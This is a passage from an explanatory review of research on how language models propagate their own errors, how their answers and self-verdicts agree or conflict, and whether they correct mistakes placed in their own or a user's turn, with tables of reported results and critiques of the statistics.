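Chakrabarti also ran a narrower version, intervening only in the tokens between two consecutive fabrications, and reports that this prevented 21–60% of the second fabrications. But every answer in this test was chosen because its second claim was unsupported, so any disturbance that led the model to write a different claim would have produced some supported ones by chance. In the table of consecutive claims, Qwen3-8B follows a fabrication with a supported claim half the time, while the intervention prevented only 33–39% of its second fabrications. An arbitrary disturbance in the same place would have been a useful comparison.

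Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by changing an earlier claim and checking the later ones. They made the first sentence of a biography wrong (in one case by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day) and had GPT-4o continue. The error had essentially no effect on the rest of the biography, with 91.17% of later facts supported after the altered sentence and 90.79% after the original.

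They did find that longer biographies were less accurate, with 94.5% of facts supported at 100 words and about 90.5% at 500. They attribute this to the model using its most reliable facts first and then running out. When they asked for 200 words on each of two topics instead of 400 words on one, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points. Running out of facts could also explain part of the decline that Chakrabarti measured. A small model with few reliable facts would make errors from the start, so its accuracy would have less room to decline than that of a larger model that starts out accurate.

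The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims and no clear correlation between claims further apart. They called the effect weak. When each claim is marked right or wrong, this correlation roughly equals the difference in the table of consecutive claims, which ranges from 0.06 to 0.21.

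The rest of a biography also depends very little on the date of birth. In contrast, when GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime, it then needed a factor to justify that answer. Errors probably spread when later text has to be consistent with them, and the biography experiment hardly tests that case.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether past errors make new ones more likely even when the new step is easy. They gave a model a list pairing words with numbers. In each turn, the user named a word and the model added its number to a running total. They rewrote the model's earlier replies to make a chosen share of them wrong, then scored its reply at turn 100. A reply counted as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

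Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the errors caused the drop. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as errors were added. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

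These studies don't establish how many of the later errors are snowballed claims. Neither Chakrabarti nor Zhao and colleagues ask a model to judge its later claims in a new session, so some of the fabrications may be claims that the model would repeat whenever asked.

### Does reasoning first solve the problem?

All 11 models in Chakrabarti's study ran without a reasoning phase. *Reasoning models*, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, write out long working before they answer, which removes the early commitment that led GPT-4 into error. Sinha and colleagues found that this working made a large difference when they asked models to sum several numbers in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle more than six without writing out intermediate steps, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with reasoning.

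Training may also supply examples of corrected errors, which Zhang and colleagues suggested ordinary text lacks. Developers train many reasoning models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model works through problems itself and training reinforces the attempts that end in a correct answer. In some of those attempts the model makes a mistake and recovers from it, so it practices continuing after its own errors.

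In the running-total task, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier reply was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those replies, so they seem to have ignored the errors rather than recognised them. For models without reasoning, an instruction to check their answers did not fully remove the effect of earlier errors, while deleting earlier turns reduced it.

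A model can't always ignore what came before. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a question together with an incorrect draft solution, and told them to check the draft before writing a new solution. On 13 questions from a 2025 mathematics competition, the share of correct answers changed as follows:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
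| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |

On three other sets of competition questions, GPT-5's results ranged from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 6, while GPT-OSS-20B lost between 27 and 38. The strongest models are much less affected, but each set had only 10 to 21 questions, so small changes could be noise. (The Gemini results need extra caution, since the paper prints identical figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on the questions in the table.)

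Cheng and colleagues repeated the test, this time telling the models in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warning them not to copy it. Most scores still dropped substantially. They also looked separately at the replies in which the model itself correctly called the draft wrong. In these, OpenReasoning-Nemotron models recovered to about their normal accuracy or better, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy.

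GPT-OSS-20B rejected the draft and still did worse afterwards, which matters for the 2023 experiments because they did not ask GPT-4 to check its claims in the same session. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, models that had seen a wrong draft wrote solutions structurally closer to it, even when the prompt labelled the draft wrong. Rejecting an error apparently doesn't remove its influence. However, most of the drafts came from other models, and they appeared in the prompt rather than in the model's own reasoning.

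Models can also repeat an earlier mistake. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open models answered a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, more than 75% of their wrong answers matched a mistake already in the conversation. Each question had three wrong options, so a wrong answer picked at random would match any particular one a third of the time.

### Do reasoning models recover from errors inside their reasoning?

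*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the 2023 design because it tests both judging a piece of reasoning and continuing from it. The researchers used smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion weights. In one test, the model judged whether a piece of reasoning was helpful for a question. In the other, the researchers placed the same reasoning at the start of the model's working, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

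The models easily recognised reasoning about an unrelated question, such as one on photosynthesis in the middle of an algebra problem. But when it appeared in their own working, they often continued it, and their accuracy on the original question dropped sharply. Larger models recovered less well than smaller ones from short unrelated passages. This resembles snowballing because the model can reject the material when asked about it but still builds on it.

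With incorrect reasoning, by contrast, the models were poor at recognising a flawed solution to the right question, and did worse at this than at solving the question from scratch. They also recovered poorly from such solutions. A hint to think again helped considerably, but accuracy stayed well below normal. So for ordinary mistakes, much of the problem may be that these models do not notice the error. The errors came from a weaker model, which the researchers chose because it often went wrong, so these errors may differ from the larger models' own mistakes.

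Results for naturally arising errors are mixed. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on six benchmarks. On some that reward step-by-step work, the reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as the ordinary ones, though on one of these, a set of visual puzzles, they still recovered only 23.0% of the time. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher overall (58.4% against 54.1%). When the analysis found no failure in the working, both kinds of model were right 96–99% of the time.

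In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding from such figures that an error in the working carries through to the answer. Working that contains a factual error tends to end in a wrong answer, but a hard question could cause both. To show that an error propagated, a researcher needs to find that later steps depended on it, or change it and see whether the answer changes.

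A close successor to the 2023 test would take both false and true claims from a reasoning model's own working and ask the model about them in a new session. It would also compare claims that the model later retracted with claims that it kept. This requires access to the working, but according to the survey, some providers show only a summary or nothing.

### Do activations during reasoning predict a wrong answer?

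A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes that it may be wrong and tries again, so its reasoning can contain several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the 2023 snowballing paper, studied these answers in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They split the reasoning wherever the model changed course and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash mark each intermediate answer right or wrong. They then trained probes on the model's activations at the end of each part to predict whether that part's answer was correct.

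They score the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe for an 8-billion-weight reasoning model scored 0.84 on mathematics problems, and one for a 32-billion-weight model scored above 0.9 on competition problems. Probes trained on an ordinary 8-billion-weight model did much worse than those trained on the reasoning model of the same size, which suggests that training on long reasoning strengthened the signal.

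The probes did worse on a different kind of problem from the one they were trained on. A probe trained on school mathematics scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles, close to guessing. A general signal of wrong answers should carry over better, so part of what the probes detect may be specific to each kind of problem.

The researchers also report that the activations predict whether an intermediate answer will be correct before the model has written it. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way to the answer and 79% at its peak. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because about 77% of the intermediate answers in this dataset were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would do almost as well as the best result. AUC is the safer measure here, and it also rose as the model got closer to the answer.

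The researchers stopped the model as soon as the probe estimated at least an 85% chance that an intermediate answer was right. This saved about 24% of the tokens, while accuracy barely changed (88.2%, compared with 88.6% without stopping). They conclude that the model contains information about correctness that it fails to use. The saving shows that the model keeps checking answers that are already right. To find the opposite failure, building on a wrong answer, they would have to count the cases in which the model kept an answer that the probe had scored low.

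A probe that predicts correctness also doesn't show that the model uses the same information. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained a model on a puzzle that asks for a way to combine given numbers into a target, then looked for the *attention heads* it used to check its attempts. Attention heads are the components that pass information between positions in the text. Disabling as few as three of them stopped the model from verifying its answers. The researchers found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model, but the puzzle is much easier to check than most questions, since the model only has to compare its result with a target already in the prompt.

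## When a model's answer and its verdict conflict, which is right?

GPT-4 was right to reject its claim that 13 × 745 = 9677, but in September 2023 ChatGPT correctly answered 15 to "what is 7 + 8" and then wrongly called "7 + 8 = 15" false. In both cases, a user who can't check the arithmetic sees only that the answer and the verdict contradict each other.

How often the verdict is right depends partly on how often the generator is right. An earlier example had a validator that rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. With a generator that got 60% of questions right, 84% of the rejected answers were wrong. With the same validator, that share rises to 98% if the generator gets only 13% right, and falls to about 7% if it gets 99% right, as a model might on simple sums. On easy questions, we should therefore expect most conflicts to be false rejections, like that of 7 + 8 = 15, even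 with a fairly good validator.

### How often do answers and verdicts agree?

*Generator–validator consistency* is how often a model's verdict on an answer matches whether it gave that answer as correct. Li and colleagues randomise which verdict counts as consistent, so that a validator can't get a perfect score by approving everything.

In their arithmetic task, the prompt asks for one correct and one incorrect answer. For 89541 − 9374, the generator might offer 80167 as correct and 98815 as incorrect. The validator then sees one of the two, picked at random. Let *r* be 1 if the generator offered that answer as correct and −1 if it offered it as incorrect, and let *v* be 1 if the validator replies "True" and −1 if it replies "False". Then

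consistency = the share of cases in which *v* = *r*.

A validator that always replies "True" now scores about 50%, the same as random guessing. In the question-answering task, the generator writes a correct answer and a misleading one, such as "Walter" and "John" for Bruce Willis's real first name. The validator then picks between them without being told which is which. In the task of rewriting a sentence in a given style, the validator picks between the original and the rewrite.

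These are the results from June 2023, in percent. Alpaca-30B is an open model with 30 billion weights.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 67.7 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Changing one number in a sum to reach a target | 66.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Writing in a persona that conflicts with the task | 79.6 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Question answering | 89.6 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
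| Rewriting in a style | 92.6 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| Harmless replies to harmful questions | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 79.1 | 75.8 | 59.9 |

GPT-4 was almost always consistent on question answering but close to the 50% chance level on the persona task. After correcting for chance, its average of 75.8% becomes only about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) makes the same correction for ten models, over 3,951 tests, and finds that agreement still varies with the model and the type of test. One of the failures it presents comes from Google's Gemini 2.5.

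### What a consistency score leaves out

The consistency score doesn't show whether the generator or the validator made the mistake. Suppose a generator is right half the time when asked for a correct answer and always wrong when asked for an incorrect one. A perfect validator would reject half of the first group of answers and all of the second, so consistency would be 75% if the groups were the same size. A perfect generator paired with a validator that errs a quarter of the time would also score 75%.

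The persona task shows how a low score can result from the generator's error. In Li and colleagues' example, the generator must write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate of gun control. It writes that the right to bear arms is critical. Asked which persona probably wrote this, the validator picks an advocate of the Second Amendment. The test counts this as inconsistent, but the validator read the text correctly and the generator failed to stay in character.

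When a study also reports how accurate the answers and verdicts were, we can sometimes work out which of them caused most of the conflicts. On the task of changing one number to reach a target, a version of Alpaca-30B that reasoned step by step answered correctly 44.1% of the time, while its validator was 97.0% accurate. The model's consistency was 71.2%, close to the 71% expected from these two figures if the validator's few errors were spread evenly. Nearly all the conflicts must then have been wrong answers that the validator correctly rejected, the opposite of the 7 + 8 case.

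Agreement between the answer and the verdict doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since both can contain the same mistake. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) treats this as a blind spot of evaluations that have no answer key. Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy, as Li and colleagues found that question-answering accuracy was 10 points higher where the two agreed than where they conflicted.

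### Training a model to agree with itself

This higher accuracy suggested a way to improve a model without an answer key, which Li and colleagues call *consistency fine-tuning*:

1. Give the model a set of questions without answers, and collect its answers and its verdicts on them.
2. Throw away every pair in which the answer and the verdict conflict.
3. Train the model to make the remaining answers and verdicts more probable.
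4. Use the trained model to produce a new set of pairs, filter these too, and train the original model on them.

The generator thus learns from answers that the validator approved, and the validator learns from verdicts that fit the generator's answers. According to the abstract, Alpaca-30B's consistency rose from 60% to 93%. In the detailed results, it rose from 65% to 94% after three rounds. The starting figure is higher there because the model reasoned step by step on the two arithmetic tasks. Training on all the pairs, including those that conflicted, left consistency at 63%, so the gain came from filtering out the conflicts.

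The table compares the original model with the one from the third round, in percent. GPT-4 graded the generator's work on the last three tasks.

| Task | Consistency | Generator quality | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 62.9 → 96.5 | 66.8 → 72.7 | 74.3 → 82.9 |
| Reaching a target | 71.2 → 97.0 | 44.1 → 47.5 | 97.0 → 96.3 |
| Question answering | 79.9 → 96.4 | 66.3 → 67.5 | 65.4 → 69.6 |
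| Persona | 49.0 → 98.0 | 41.8 → 83.7 | 81.7 → 99.6 |
| Style | 75.9 → 93.9 | 89.2 → 88.4 | 75.4 → 85.3 |
| Harmful questions | 51.6 → 82.8 | 75.4 → 83.7 | 85.7 → 96.7 |

On average, the generator improved by 10 points and the validator by 8.5. (The abstract gives 16 and 6.3, and the text gives 14 and 6.5.) About 70% of the generator's gain came from the persona task. On question answering and style, the generator hardly changed.

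Accuracy also didn't keep rising with consistency. On the target task, the generator's accuracy reached 63.1% after one round but fell to 47.5% by the third, while consistency rose from 82.4% to 97.0%.

The addition and subtraction results suggest that training removed many conflicts by teaching the validator to accept the generator's mistakes. After three rounds, the generator and validator agreed in 96.5% of cases. Since about half the cases are answers offered as correct, the validator must have accepted at least 93% of those. But only 72.7% of the generator's answers were right, so at least 20 of every 100 answers offered as correct were wrong but accepted, which is about three quarters of the generator's errors. This assumes that the paper measured consistency and accuracy on the same kind of answers. If it did, an overseer who relied on conflicts to spot errors would have lost most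 of the warnings.

Li and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to the model's relative skill at answering and judging. If one skill is much stronger, the filtered pairs mostly reflect what the model already does well with that skill, and only the weaker one can improve. If each skill is stronger on different cases, both can improve. The model also has to be reasonably good at both already. With the smaller Alpaca-7B, consistency rose on both tasks they tried, but the quality of its style rewrites fell slightly, from 61.2% to 59.8%.

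### Scoring every candidate answer

Li and colleagues test only answers that the model produced. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose the stricter requirement that, across a whole set of candidate answers, those with a higher generator score should also have a higher validator score. This matters when a model judges text it would never have written, as models often do when marking other models' work.

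Both scores are log-odds:

generator score = log [*p*(answer) ÷ (1 − *p*(answer))]

validator score = log [*p*("Yes") ÷ *p*("No")]

For the generator, *p* is the probability of the answer's first token after a prompt such as "A poodle is a kind of". For the validator, *p* is the probability of each reply to a question such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" Consistency is the correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

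After "Olives are a kind of", the most probable next token for Google's small Gemma-2-2B model was "fruit", yet the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. Olives are fruit in the botanical sense, so the completion was right. The model also favoured "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gave "mammal" a low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". Neither output was wrong in that case, because "dog" is a more natural way to finish the sentence.

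On a test of such category words, the correlation for Gemma-2-2B was 0.76. Part of this reflects accuracy, since two scores that are both higher for right answers than for wrong ones will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. The correlation was 0.55 among right answers and 0.45 among wrong ones. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it was only 0.19 among right answers.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of examples. Whenever the generator scored one example clearly higher than the other, the training pushed the validator to give that example a higher probability of "Yes". The correlation rose by an average of 0.32 across their models and tasks, and it reached 0.94 for category words.

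Some of this agreement came with a loss of accuracy. On TriviaQA, Gemma-2-2B's correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of right answers that its validator accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%. The share that its generator ranked among its 100 most probable continuations fell from 88.6% to 44.5%. The generators of the two Llama models in the study lost little accuracy.

Training the generator to follow the validator raised the correlation less. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the generator's probabilities may be more reliable than the validator's, because a model learns to predict text from the start, while its ability to judge answers comes largely from later training that can spoil calibration. This is a hypothesis, and the training results are only indirect evidence about which score was more accurate.

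### Competition between right answers

The poodle example points to a problem with the definition itself, which some of the same researchers take up a year later. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the generator and validator scores shouldn't match, even in a perfectly consistent model.

Their example is a question asking what a sudden blockage in the heart's blood supply is called. Both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are correct, so a good validator should accept each with a probability near 1. A generator can't give both a probability near 1, because its probabilities for all possible replies add up to 1. It will favour "heart attack", which is what most people say. A low probability for "myocardial infarction" reflects how rarely people use the term and doesn't mean the model would reject it as false.

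A generator splits its probability among different right answers, just as it does among different wordings of the same answer. There are seven noble gases, so a generator that named each equally often would give each a probability of about 14%, while a validator should accept all seven.

To separate the two effects, the paper imagines an ideal agent that is unsure which answers are right but never gives one that it takes to be wrong. The probability that this agent gives an answer is then the product of two things:

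*p*(given as correct) = *p*(right) × *s*

Here *p*(right) is the validator's probability and *s* is how likely the agent is to choose this answer when it takes it to be right. Now ask the agent for an *incorrect* answer. With *s*′ as the chance of choosing this answer when it takes it to be wrong,

*p*(given as incorrect) = (1 − *p*(right)) × *s*′

Dividing the first by the second gives

*p*(given as correct) ÷ *p*(given as incorrect) = [*p*(right) ÷ (1 − *p*(right))] × (*s* ÷ *s*′).

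If a rare term is equally rare in both situations, *s* and *s*′ are about the same and cancel, leaving the validator's odds on the right. The researchers therefore compare the validator with this ratio instead of with the generator's raw probability.

Invented numbers show what this does to the heart question.

| Answer | Probability when asked for a correct answer | Probability when asked for an incorrect answer | Ratio | Implied *p*(right) |
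|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart attack | 0.90 | 0.009 | 100 | 99% |
| myocardial infarction | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 100 | 99% |
| stroke | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 9% |

The wrong answer "stroke" has a higher raw probability than "myocardial infarction", so the generator seems to rank a wrong answer above a right one that its validator would accept. The ratio ranks both right answers far above the wrong one, so the apparent conflict was only about wording.

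With real models, the correction removed part of the gap before any training. The researchers tried two versions. The first uses the answer's probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect answer, as above, and the second uses the probability of the text without a question. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as "write an email with at least ten placeholders", the second version raised the correlation between Gemma-2-9B's generator and validator from 0.16 to 0.44. It also raised the generator's AUC, the chance of ranking a right response above a wrong one, from 0.575 to 0.81. On category words, the first version raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.81. On programming problems, however, the second version reduced the correlation for a larger Gemma model from 0.34 to 0.22, while the first raised it slightly.

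No one can check directly whether *s* and *s*′ are close, as the paper acknowledges. The ideal agent also describes some behaviour in the 2023 experiments poorly. It can be uncertain, but it never gives an answer it believes is wrong, so it can't produce a snowballed claim. GPT-4 wrote a false product because it had already called 9677 composite in its reply, and the ideal-agent model includes nothing that corresponds to this.

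The objection applies more to studies that compare probabilities than to those that compare statements. Competing wordings might explain the conflict when a generator assigns a true answer a probability of only 3%, but not when ChatGPT answers 15 and then calls 15 false.

Rodriguez and colleagues also used their correction to train the generator to rank candidates as the validator does. For Gemma-2-9B on IFEval, the correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.63. The validator's accuracy stayed about the same or improved in all six combinations of model and task. Unlike Li and colleagues, they needed an answer key, because part of the training used answers already marked right or wrong. They tested how the models ranked fixed sets of candidates and did not show that the models' own answers became more accurate.

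### Is the validator usually more accurate?

People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, 2024) tested whether this holds for language models. They tested 14 models, from LLaMA-2-7B to GPT-4-turbo, on mathematics, general knowledge, common misconceptions and following instructions.

Each model answered a question several times, then saw its own answers and picked the one it judged best. The researchers compared the score of that answer with the score of one drawn at random. Both scores come from the same set of answers, so they share a scale and have the same upper and lower limits. If the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones, the answer it picked should score higher.

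Picking brought no statistically significant gain in 54 of 56 combinations of model and task. The two significant gains were both on TriviaQA, 3.2 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5. On the same task, GPT-4-turbo went from 79.9% to 80.1%, while LLaMA-2-7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2%, far worse than choosing at random.

The lack of a significant gain doesn't prove that a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If all of a model's answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, picking among them can't change the score. GPT-4-turbo already got 93.6% on school mathematics, so most of its sets of answers probably contained no wrong ones to reject. In the paper's illustration, the four answers about the last US state to bring back alcohol after prohibition are "Utah", "Utah (State)", "State of Utah" and "Miami", so a random pick is right three times out of four. A comparison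 with a perfect picker would show how much improvement was possible. The strongest models also improved slightly on nearly every task.

Jiang and colleagues then made the wrong answers in TriviaQA easier to spot by replacing each one with a correct answer to a different question. With this change, the models picked the right answer far more often than chance. A model that can reject an answer about the wrong subject may still fail to reject its own plausible error, so tests with easy wrong answers will overstate how reliable its verdicts are.

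Newer models seemed to reverse the result. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions with known answers, and had each model judge the others' answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly, but 65% of its verdicts were right. Accuracy at judging answers rose faster than accuracy at answering from weaker to stronger models.

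These two percentages are hard to compare because someone guessing at an open question will almost never be right, while someone guessing between "correct" and "incorrect" will be right half the time. On questions this hard, a validator can do much better than that by rejecting every answer.

A further test in the paper covers 500 answers, 100 from each of five models. The published figures imply that 65 were right, so rejecting every answer would have been 87% accurate. We can also calculate the rejection and false-alarm rates from these figures.

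| Validator | Accuracy | Rejection rate | False-alarm rate | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 22% | 11% | 9% | 89% | 13% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58% | 55% | 22% | 94% | 21% |
| o3, majority of five checks | 73% | 76% | 43% | 92% | 26% |
| Two models, three-stage checks, both must accept | 85% | 94% | 75% | 89% | 40% |
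| Rejects everything | 87% | 100% | 100% | 87% | – |

When one of these validators rejected an answer, it was right about nine times out of ten, mostly because the questions were hard and 87% of the answers were wrong. The strictest validator had the highest accuracy of the four, but its rejections were barely informative because it also rejected three quarters of the right answers. Its acceptances were more useful, since 40% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 13% of all answers. o3 with a simple prompt gave the most informative rejections, even though its accuracy was only 58%.

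So o3's verdicts did contain information, which Jiang and colleagues could not show for most of their models. The comparison isn't exact, because o3 was mostly judging other models' answers and could have improved its results by favouring answers from the better models. Producing and judging answers were also partly separate skills, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3 was the better validator.

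Nie and colleagues also used a multi-stage o3 validator to check models' answers to 500 unanswered Stack Exchange questions. The validator accepted answers to 144 of them. Human reviewers were able to check 91 of those questions and confirmed correct answers to 10. Some of the answers that failed review cited nonexistent references, which the validator had missed. An answer to a question this hard is probably wrong even if a validator accepts it.

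In 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues measured the generator and the validator by AUC on the same candidates, which avoids the problem of different chance levels. The validator was ahead by 13 to 22 points in five of their six combinations of model and task, even after the correction for wording. In the sixth, Gemma-2-9B on IFEval, the correction brought the generator's AUC to roughly 0.78, about the same as the validator's, so most of the validator's apparent advantage there came from using raw probabilities.

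This doesn't show that validators are better in general, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which the validator was stronger and left out models whose validators did badly. Most of the candidates also came from other models or human-made lists, so a high score doesn't show that a validator would catch its own generator's errors.

Gemma's "Yes" or "No" verdicts on IFEval also left out much of the information in the probabilities behind them. Its validator ranked a right response above a wrong one 78% of the time, but when the researchers accepted or rejected each response according to whether "Yes" or "No" was more probable, only 59.7% of the verdicts were right. The prompt told the model to reply "No" if it was uncertain, which may have moved the cut-off to the wrong place.

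## Does a model catch an error only when it seems to be someone else's?

A validator in a new session has no sign that the answer it is judging came from the same model, which may partly explain why it can reject the answer. Chat software marks text as either the user's turn or the model's turn, so a researcher can put the same mistake in either turn and see where the model corrects it. Tsui (2025) ran this test in *Self-Correction Bench* on 14 open models that answer without a reasoning phase.

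### The same error in two places

In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3." In the other condition, the user only asks the question, and Tsui puts the wrong answer at the start of the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, then lets the model continue. In the printed example, the model corrected the user's 3 to 2, but it stopped without correcting the 3 in its own turn.

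A trial counts as a success if the model reaches the right final answer. Let *a* be the success rate when the error is in the model's turn and *b* the rate when it is in the user's message. Then

blind spot = 1 − *a* ÷ *b*.

If a model succeeds 20% of the time in its own turn and 60% of the time in the user's, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 67%. Rates of 2% and 6% would give the same score, so it helps to know the two rates as well.

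These are the average success rates of the 14 models on the three datasets. The last column applies the formula to the averages.

| Dataset | Errors | Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | Off-by-one answers and reversed comparisons on trivial questions | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 45% |
| GSM8K-SC | Mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into solutions to school mathematics problems | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79% |
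| PRM800K-SC | Mistakes that language models made on harder mathematics problems | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 68% |

Tsui calculates the blind spot for each model and reports an average of 64.5%, but the models vary a lot. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

The closed models in the study had smaller blind spots, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was in the user's message but only 42.7% when it was in the model's own turn, a difference that ignorance can't explain.

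But the two conditions differ in more than who seems to have made the error. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but when its own turn already contains "The answer is 3." it can stop there, as it would after any complete answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the conversation, and so makes no claim about authorship itself. A model can also succeed by solving the question again without noticing the error.

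The size of the blind spot also depends on the errors. Qwen2.5-72B recovered from 58% of the errors in its own turn on GSM8K-SC but only 15% on PRM800K-SC. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B recovered surprisingly well from errors inserted into their own reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, they roughly matched the reasoning model QwQ.

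### Why would a model leave its own error uncorrected?

Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models rarely retract answers because their training text contains few mistakes followed by corrections. Tsui looked for corrections in the example replies that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant, by counting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In four common collections of ordinary replies, the typical reply contained none of these words, and at least 95% of replies contained no more than one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical reply contained 30 and 170. (Those replies are also much longer, which must account for part of the difference.)

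If a lack of correction examples causes the problem, adding some should reduce it. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 pieces of reasoning that included corrections, and its average blind spot fell by 76%. On GSM8K-SC, its success rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. That fall accounts for part of the improvement, since the blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35% if the second rate had stayed the same. Over 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

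Adding "Wait" after the error had an even larger effect and required no training. It reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average and raised the success rate in the model's own turn from 29% to 75%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. In all these trials the preceding text contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. This matters because someone who can't tell which answers are wrong would have to add "Wait" to all of them.

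Tsui also looked for a cause inside two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Let *h* be a model's activations at the last token of the error. The *conversational-role direction* is the average difference between the two conditions:

*d* = average of (*h* with the error in the model's turn − *h* with the error in the user's message).

When the model processes an error in its own turn, subtracting a multiple of *d* moves the activations towards what they would be if the error were in the user's message. If those activations affect whether the model corrects itself, the subtraction should make it do so more often.

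Subtracting three times *d* raised Llama's success rate on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The direction *d* came from GSM8K-SC, but subtracting it also raised success on PRM800K-SC from 2.0% to 13.4%. The gains for Qwen were smaller. This is good evidence that the difference between the two conditions partly controls whether these models correct errors, although Llama remained far below the 65.2% it achieved when the error was in the user's message. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along *d*, so it probably works another way.

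### Does it matter who wrote the error?

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's working. They then told the model to check its reasoning and point out any mistake. In other versions of the test, they also repeated the false step word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who tested GPT-4 on prime numbers.)

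In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these placements made the model significantly more likely to call the step wrong. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the step when it appeared only in the working, but rejected it in 26 of 30 cases when it was also in the memory block.

To test whether repeating a claim simply draws attention to it, the researchers put the second copy inside the working too. This raised the rejection rate by only about 7 points. But apparent authorship doesn't fully explain the effect either. For Qwen2.5-72B, putting plain brackets around the claim raised the rate from 17% to 33%, although brackets don't show who wrote it. The memory block raised it to 70%. Chen and colleagues argue that a model readily rejects a claim only when the claim stands out as a separate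 object.

The placement made little difference to the final answers. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false step, so a model that didn't mention it hadn't necessarily relied on it. But in Tsui's experiment, the placement greatly changed the number of right answers. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues always told the model to check its reasoning, and Tsui did not.

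The experiments included only cases in which the model had failed to correct the error without being told to check, and every repeated claim was false. Some of the increase could therefore come from the model being more willing to dispute any claim in a user's message or a memory block, whether true or false.

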